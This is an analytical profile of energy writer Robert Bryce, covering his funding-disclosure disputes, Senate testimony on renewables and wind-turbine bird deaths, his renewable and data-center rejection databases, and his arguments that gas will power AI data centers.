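On October 6, 2011, the day The Wall Street Journal ran Bryce's column comparing climate science to the neutrino result, a watchdog group called the Checks and Balances Project sent The New York Times a petition. More than 50 journalists and educators had signed it, according to InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center. They asked the paper to disclose its opinion writers' financial conflicts of interest and used Bryce as their example, because the Manhattan Institute took money from energy companies and the Times had not told readers.

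Arthur Brisbane, the paper's public editor, who assessed complaints about its journalism, replied in his column on October 29. "I don't think Mr. Bryce is masquerading as anything," he wrote, adding that experts generally have a point of view. He called the institute's dependence on such funding slight, at about 2.5 percent of its budget over ten years. Brisbane rejected the charge against Bryce, and DeSmog describes his reply as a dismissal, but he also called the transparency of authors an important issue.

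The 2.5 percent figure covers less than the petitioners asked about. The Manhattan Institute works on many subjects besides energy. If its energy program took up a tenth of the budget and received all the industry money, that money would have paid for a quarter of the program. Brisbane's figure neither rules this out nor shows that it happened.

DeSmog and Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, are advocacy organizations that describe the institute's funding from ExxonMobil and Koch interests as significant. In 2011 Media Matters counted 39 media appearances in which the outlet had not mentioned Bryce's industry ties. In February 2012 DeSmog accused him of evading a question about the funding. Media Matters complained again in 2015, about his columns for Bloomberg, under the headline "oil pays his salary". That wording overstates the role of donations that amounted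 to a few percent of his employer's budget. The petition's more modest request is justified, since a reader weighing an argument for gas would reasonably want to know that gas producers helped fund the writer's employer.

The funding does not explain all of his views. He attacked ethanol subsidies in Slate in July 2005, before he held any of these posts. In May 2010 he argued in The New York Times against spending $2 billion a year on capturing carbon dioxide from power plants, a technology that could have helped coal plants stay open under climate rules. He thought carbon capture would cut the plants' output too much and that few people would want to live near the pipelines and storage sites.

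Bryce later raised questions about his opponents' funding. In a February 2023 newsletter, which InfluenceWatch summarizes, he added up the 2021 revenue of the 25 largest nonprofits that he considered opposed to hydrocarbons or nuclear power. The total was $4.5 billion, up from about $1.8 billion in 2017, while the 25 largest nonprofit associations representing hydrocarbon and nuclear producers took in $990 million. The totals show that environmental groups are well funded, but the comparison is lopsided. It counts all the revenue of groups such as the Sierra Club, whatever they spend it on, and leaves out what oil, gas and coal companies spend directly on lobbying and advertising. It also doesn't address whether a newspaper should tell readers who funds a writer's employer.

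### The 2009 forecast on renewable energy

Bryce has testified before Congress seven times. On March 17, 2009, he appeared before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources at a hearing on energy development on public lands and the outer continental shelf. He was still at Energy Tribune, and the Senate record lists him as an author and energy journalist. He told the senators that he spoke only for himself, belonged to "the disgusted party", and was not a scientist or engineer but knew how to use a calculator.

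His main example was the Cardinal coal mine in western Kentucky, which he had visited the month before. It produced about 15,000 tons of coal a day, with as much raw energy as 66,000 barrels of oil. All the wind turbines and solar panels in the United States produced the equivalent of 76,000 barrels a day, or 0.16 percent of the 47.4 million barrels' worth of energy the country used. He concluded that renewable sources alone could not replace hydrocarbons within two to three decades, and called that "a very conservative estimate".

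Bryce was comparing the heat in the mine's coal with the electricity generated by wind and solar. He admitted this in a footnote to his written statement, where he cut the mine's output by two-thirds, to 22,000 barrels, but he did not mention the adjustment when he spoke. With the lower figure, American wind and solar equaled about three and a half Cardinal mines instead of just over one.

His forecast, which runs to between 2029 and 2039, has held so far, with hydrocarbons still supplying a little over 80 percent of American energy in 2024. But wind and solar grew faster than his testimony suggested. He said the country could and should double them three times. By 2024 their output had doubled four times, from about 47 terawatt-hours a year to about 750, and they supplied some 17 percent of the country's electricity.

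The forecast was also easy to get right. At the same hearing, Dan Arvizu, director of the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, estimated only that developing a tenth of the wind, solar and biomass potential on public lands, along with known geothermal sites, could supply half the country's electricity. He did not predict that this would happen by any particular date, but he cited a government scenario in which wind would supply 20 percent of American electricity by 2030, with 300 gigawatts of turbines. The country had only about half that capacity at the end of 2024, so Bryce's caution about wind was more accurate than that scenario.

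Senator Lisa Murkowski asked Bryce whether a tenfold increase in wind and solar would reduce oil imports. He said no, because they produce electricity and American cars ran on oil. He said the key issue was storing energy, both on a large scale and in forms small enough for vehicles. Senator Byron Dorgan replied that renewable power would matter once cars ran on electricity. Wind and solar have since grown sixteenfold, but net oil imports fell mainly because of shale drilling, which is consistent with Bryce's answer. Most cars in the United States still burn gasoline, so Dorgan's point is only beginning to apply there.

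Bryce made his best prediction that day when he told the committee that new drilling methods had assured the country of abundant gas supplies, probably for decades. He complained that no one had mentioned this all morning. He also called energy independence a delusion, without considering how far those methods might bring the country toward it.

### Wind turbines, birds and eagles

On February 25, 2014, Bryce testified as a Manhattan Institute fellow to the oversight subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works. The hearing was about how to protect wildlife and other natural resources from a changing climate, according to the committee's *Natural Resource Adaptation* (2016). Bryce argued that climate policy was itself the threat to wildlife, because more wind turbines would kill more protected birds, including bald eagles. Since wind companies received a federal tax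 credit, he said, taxpayers would be "subsidizing the slaughter" in return for "infinitesimally small" cuts in carbon dioxide.

That last claim depends on whether wind power's savings are compared with global or American emissions. American turbines generated about 140 terawatt-hours in 2012. If they displaced coal and gas plants emitting 0.6 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they avoided about 84 million tons. That is about a quarter of a percent of global emissions, but between 1 and 2 percent of American emissions.

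In a May 2016 Wall Street Journal column, Bryce wrote that American turbines killed about 573,000 birds in 2012. The figure comes from a 2013 estimate by the ecologist K. Shawn Smallwood. Scott Loss and colleagues made a lower estimate the same year, between 140,000 and 328,000 deaths a year. At the 2014 hearing, Senator James Inhofe had put the number at 1.4 million birds. Smallwood also estimated 888,000 bat deaths, which would bring his total to about 1.46 million, so Inhofe may have been counting bats as birds.

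Media Matters replied to the 2016 column by citing a Daily Kos post that attributed only "about 3 percent" of human-caused eagle deaths to turbines. DeSmog repeats the objection. It is a fair response to a large total presented without context, since cats and windows kill far more birds than turbines do. It is less convincing for eagles because they breed slowly, so a population can suffer from losses that would be trivial for sparrows, and because American wind capacity has roughly doubled since 2015.

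Bald eagles, which Bryce stressed because they appear on the national seal, have thrived alongside wind turbines. The Fish and Wildlife Service estimated that the lower 48 states had about 316,700 of them in 2019, four times as many as a decade earlier. Golden eagles are much scarcer. Federal biologists who studied them in the West reported in 2022 that people caused more than half the deaths of birds over a year old, mainly through shooting, collisions (including with turbines), electrocution and poisoning. Bryce's concern is therefore better founded for golden eagles than for bald eagles.

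He had a stronger case on law enforcement. For years he complained that federal prosecutors charged oil companies and electric utilities, but not wind companies, over dead birds. The first such conviction of a wind company came in November 2013, three months before his testimony, when a Duke Energy subsidiary pleaded guilty over the deaths of birds, including 14 golden eagles, at two Wyoming wind farms. In 2022 a NextEra Energy subsidiary also pleaded guilty and acknowledged that at least 150 eagles had died at its wind farms since 2012.

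## Films, podcast, Substack and the coverage of AI's power demand

Bryce's last think-tank fellowship ended in September 2021, and he now publishes most of his work himself. He had already made a feature documentary, *Juice: How Electricity Explains the World*, which some sources date to 2019 and others to 2020. He then co-produced a five-part series, *Juice: Power, Politics and The Grid*, directed by his colleague Tyson Culver. The series took about four years to make and was released free on YouTube in January 2024. Bryce (2024) wrote in *Two Years On Substack, A Review Of 2024, & 30% Off* that it had more than three million views by that December.

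His favorite episode covers the Osage Nation's long legal fight in Oklahoma with Enel, an Italian energy company. In December 2023, a federal judge found that Enel had violated the tribe's sovereignty by building a 150-megawatt wind farm without permission to mine the tribe's minerals. In *Tally Of US Wind & Solar Rejections Hits 735*, Bryce (2024) presents the case as part of a rural revolt against wind power. But the ruling was based on mineral rights, so it is little evidence for or against the merits of wind power.

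He also hosts the Power Hungry Podcast, an interview program, and recorded 11 episodes in 2024. His main work is the Substack newsletter he began in December 2022, after switching from the email service Mailchimp. He published 131 articles in its first two years. Reletter, a newsletter directory, listed 420 issues and "thousands of paid subscribers" in early November 2026. A subscription costs $10 a month or $100 a year.

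Bryce likes Substack because he can publish without anyone else's approval, which also means that some corrections come after publication. In *AI Rejected* (2026), he reported a study, not yet peer-reviewed, which claimed that data centers warm their surroundings by an average of 2 degrees Celsius. A few hours later he found an article calling the claim "wildly misleading". He linked to it and softened his description of the study, but left in his own comment that the findings "make sense".

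He also earns money from talks. He gave 45 in 2024, many of them paid, to audiences that included miners, drillers, pipeline workers, electric cooperatives and students. His review of that year lists the cities he visited but not which hosts paid him. In June 2026 he spoke to Centuri, a contractor that works on gas and electric networks and stands to gain from the growth in gas demand he described. Readers have as much reason to know about such fees as they had to know about the Manhattan Institute's donors.

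### What the rejection databases count

Bryce began the Renewable Rejection Database in 2015, "on my own time and my own dime". For each entry he gives the date, the place, the government body and links to news coverage, which makes the list easy to check. He takes submissions from readers and warns that the total may be slightly too high or too low.

Each entry records a decision rather than a project. The decision can be a denied permit, a moratorium, a court ruling, a rule on noise or distance from homes, or a resolution that merely states a county's opposition. Five of the entries for 2015 concern one proposal, Lighthouse Wind in western New York, and one of those five records only a health board's request for a full environmental review. Two others appear to record the same federal ruling against the Searchlight wind farm in Nevada. The number of projects that local opposition actually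 stopped could be lower than Bryce's total because of these repeats, or higher because one moratorium can deter several developers.

These definitions also affect his dispute with other researchers. In September 2024, his list had 735 American entries, and he accused a Columbia University report, which found at least 395 local restrictions, of omitting hundreds more. But Bryce counts rejections of individual projects as well as restrictive rules, so his total would be higher even if both lists were complete.

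He added a global version in February 2025. In *Introducing The Global Renewable Rejection Database* (2025), he called land-use conflicts "the binding constraint" on wind and solar in the United States and concluded that these sources could never supply the electricity the economy needs. A list of refusals cannot establish that without a count of approvals. The databases also leave out gas plants, pipelines and reactors, so they don't show whether the sources he prefers meet less resistance.

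Bryce started the Data Center Rejection Database on December 10, 2025, with a researcher in Berlin whom he calls Jacob. Bryce (2025), in *The Data Center Backlash Is Global*, reported "more than two dozen" American rejections or restrictions. A European edition followed in February 2026, announced in *Europe To Big Tech* (2026) with examples such as Edinburgh's unanimous refusal of a large data center. The American counts rose quickly:

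| Year | US rejections or restrictions of data centers |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 |
| 2023 | 2 |
| 2024 | 9 |
| 2025 | 49 |
| 2026, January to May | 101 |

That is a rise from about four a month in 2025 to about twenty a month in 2026. Better searching may explain some of it, since the 2025 figure grew to 49 only after Bryce and his helpers went back and added cases, and they have probably searched earlier years less thoroughly. But a fivefold increase is too large for better searching to be the main explanation.

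Bryce (2026) notes in *How anti-data center activists are taking on Big Tech* that the 2026 figures leave out projects that developers canceled or withdrew because of local opposition. His example is Compass Datacenters, which gave up an 800-acre project in Virginia after what he called "intense pushback". He has not always separated such projects from the ones he counts in his writing. He opened the article that launched the database with Google's proposal in Indianapolis, which the company withdrew minutes before the council was due to vote.

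Other trackers count different things. The news site Heatmap counts canceled projects and gets a lower total than Bryce, since a town that passes a moratorium may have no project to cancel. Including delayed projects raises the count. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reported that opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026, as many as in all of 2025. For the second quarter, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives 45 projects worth $68 billion, a figure from the research initiative Data Center Watch. A delayed project may still go ahead, and Data Center Watch warned in the notes to an earlier study that blaming delays on politics and local opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", because utilities, permits and markets also hold projects up.

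Bryce's latest count stops at the end of May, but the opposition continued. Betz (2026) reported in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters in ten states backed restrictions on data centers in November 2026. Gearino (2026), in *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election*, identified Ohio as the center of the movement. Ohio also accounted for 193 of the 735 American entries in Bryce's renewable database in 2024.

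### Why people oppose data centers

Bryce sees the opposition to data centers as a cultural revolt as much as a dispute about land. In *Top 10 Reasons Why Communities Are Fighting Data Centers* (2026), he argues that people resent a professional class that tells them what is good for them, and that they distrust the big technology companies and dislike their size and wealth. He says people fight these companies at the zoning board because they cannot fight them online. He also thinks people are defending their neighborhoods and considers "NIMBY" ("not in my back yard") a slur.

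His more concrete reasons vary in strength, but the one about jobs is well supported. About 1,500 workers were building the first data center of OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, but the finished building would have about 100 full-time employees. A JPMorgan Chase data center in New York State received nearly $77 million in tax breaks and created one permanent job. Noise is also a problem at some sites. A television reporter measured 93 decibels at a data center in Ashburn, Virginia, above the 85 at which federal safety researchers recommend hearing protection.

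Bryce is less sure about water and electricity bills. He writes that fears about water use may or may not be exaggerated, and he cites three publications that found data centers were not to blame for higher bills. One came from the Institute for Energy Research, where he was briefly a fellow, and another from consultants hired by a data center trade group. He disclosed the trade group's role but not his old fellowship. He concludes that such studies "may be accurate" and "may not matter", because voters believe otherwise.

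That is a reasonable judgment about politics, but it leaves open whether voters are right to worry about their bills. Roberts (2026) reports in *The truth about data centers and electricity prices* that analysts at the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, found that a large new customer can lower other customers' rates by as much as 6 percent or raise them by as much as 9 percent, and that regulators control most of the factors that determine the effect. Whether the worry is justified may therefore vary by state.

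In spring 2026 a conservative group claimed that foreign money was behind the opposition to data centers, and another, Power the Future, asked members of Congress to investigate a "billionaire-funded" campaign. Bryce called these claims "bogus", citing the crowds at local hearings. About 900 people came to a hearing in Box Elder County, Utah, on Stratos, a proposed data center campus of up to nine gigawatts, and most of them opposed it. At a hearing in Pocatello, Idaho, more than 60 people spoke against a data center and three spoke for it.

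Crowds like these show that the opposition is genuine, but an outside group could still have paid for lawyers or advertising. Bryce is at least consistent, since he has also rejected the claim that money from hydrocarbon companies explains resistance to wind and solar. Large crowds don't always succeed, and the Box Elder commissioners approved Stratos unanimously, although by May the project had no tenants.

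### The case for gas-powered AI

Bryce set out his argument about AI and energy most fully in the Centuri slides, starting with demand. Using figures from the data firm Aterio, he put the data center capacity under construction in the United States at 58 GW in May 2026, more than the capacity of all the power plants in Pennsylvania. Running at full power all year, those data centers would use about 500 terawatt-hours, more than a tenth of the country's electricity. Actual use will be lower, because data centers seldom draw their full rated power. Bryce also showed that Google's electricity use had more than doubled, from 15.1 terawatt-hours in 2020 to 32.2 in 2024.

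Next he argues that gas will supply most of this power. He cites the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025*, which he reads as projecting that gas will generate nearly two-thirds of the electricity for American data centers in 2035. He describes this as the electricity "needed for AI", although data centers also do much other computing. He adds that developers are building on or near the big gas fields and that pipeline companies are entering the power business. One of them, Tallgrass, plans a plant in Wyoming whose first two turbines would produce about 1,150 megawatts.

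The United States has enough gas for this. Two-thirds of 58 GW is about 39 GW, and efficient plants running nonstop at that level would burn roughly 6 billion of the 107 billion cubic feet the country produces each day. Building the plants would be harder, since 39 GW equals the output of more than thirty pairs of turbines like those in Wyoming. The plants would also emit around 120 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, between 2 and 3 percent of the country's energy emissions.

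Nuclear power comes later in his plan. One slide is titled "Nuclear Won't Power AI Anytime Soon". China was building 37.7 GW of reactors in April 2026, half the world total, and Bryce asked where the United States and Canada were. He counted 42 American companies working on small modular reactors, which are meant to be cheaper and quicker to build than large ones, but a design is still far from a working plant. The delay fits N2N but exposes a weakness in that policy, because a gas plant that opens in 2030 can run for thirty years or more, and its owners will have little reason to replace it with a reactor before then.

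Finally, Bryce treats local opposition as a growing limit on construction. He cites a May 2026 Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. But he pointed out that month that 769 data centers were under construction, compared with 89 rejections so far that year. He made no such comparison when he called local opposition the binding constraint on wind and solar.

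Amory Lovins, an energy analyst who co-founded RMI, argues that forecasts of data center demand are inflated and that renewable power is a better way to meet it. His point about forecasts is a good one, because the state totals in Bryce's own slides imply that companies have announced about four data centers for every one they are building. A utility that planned for all of them would build far too much. In *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (2026), Gearino also saw energy supply, business fundamentals and public acceptance as obstacles to the forecast growth. Bryce's 58 GW is less vulnerable than the forecasts because it covers only projects under construction, but his gas figure for 2035 is a projection and could turn out badly wrong.

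It is harder to say which fuel suits data centers better. Developers can usually install solar panels and batteries faster than they can build a large gas plant, particularly while turbine makers have long order backlogs, and speed matters to AI companies. But data centers also run at night and through cloudy weeks, so one that relied mainly on solar power would need a lot of storage or a grid connection backed by other plants. For now, some AI companies are choosing gas. Worland (2026) reported in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was relying on gas for its upcoming data centers while saying little about the effect on the climate.

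### Fermi and the AI power business

Many of the gas plants proposed for data centers may never open. Some of the best evidence comes from Fermi Inc., which Bryce has followed since it went public. The company, co-founded by former Texas governor Rick Perry, leased a site near Amarillo and planned 17 GW of power plants there, beginning with gas and adding nuclear reactors. That is three times what New York City typically uses, according to Energy Connects' *Nuclear AI Startup Fermi Promised Land and Ample Power* (2026).

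Fermi went public at the start of October 2025. That week Bryce published a skeptical article that recalled Pets.com, the online pet shop that became a symbol of the dot-com bubble. He said he did not think AI itself was a comparable fad, but he criticized the talk about how generators would meet its demand for power and called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the worst offender. Eight months later, in the Centuri slides, he quoted Altman's testimony that the abundance of energy would limit the abundance of AI. The two positions are compatible, but Altman is a weak authority for high estimates of demand because he has a commercial interest in them.

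On April 15, Bryce reported in *As Fermi Falters, Insiders Are Dumping Millions Of Shares* (2026) that people inside the company were selling stock. Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026) cited his article and reported that Griffin Perry, a co-founder and Rick Perry's son, had cut his stake by about 15 percent, or 11 million shares. The chief executive, Toby Neugebauer, left on April 17, and two days later Bryce published *Fermi Isn't Faltering, It's Imploding* (2026).

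Share sales alone are weak evidence of trouble, because founders often sell some stock to spread their risk. The lack of customers is much stronger evidence. Fermi's chief financial officer had said in March that further construction would wait for a tenant and financing. In July, Wamsted (2026) found in *First-of-a-kind cooling plan at Fermi Nuclear Project* that the company still did not know how it would cool its four planned reactors. Bryce's early doubts have held up well. When he returned to the subject in early November, in a post titled "Fermi Inc. Is Circling The Drain", Fermi still had no tenant, thirteen months after the share sale.

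This work resembles his reporting on Enron more than his books on energy density. In November 2025 he wrote about the financing of a Meta data center in Louisiana, and he later said that the deal "reeks of Enron". In October 2026 he reported that the three co-founders of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had sold $3.3 billion of its shares since March 2025. The same post covered $337 million of sales by the co-founders of Oklo, a company developing small reactors, so his support for nuclear power has not kept him from criticizing people who sell it. Later that month, the day after Anthropic filed for a public offering, he argued that its growth depended on finding enough electricity.

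### His views on AI itself

Bryce wrote in May 2026 that he is "not anti-AI." He uses AI tools every day and is amazed at how fast they improve. He called it a valid concern that the United States might lose the AI race to China. He also thinks people are right to fear for their jobs. He based this mainly on statements by business leaders, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could push unemployment to 10 percent. He also pointed to 8,000 layoffs at Meta.

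He mainly criticizes technology companies for asking communities to accept noise, large buildings and heavy demand for power while offering too little in return. He tells the companies to show people what they would gain, but doubts that this will be easy. His ten reasons for the backlash do not include the safety or control of AI systems, and he takes no position on either in that article.
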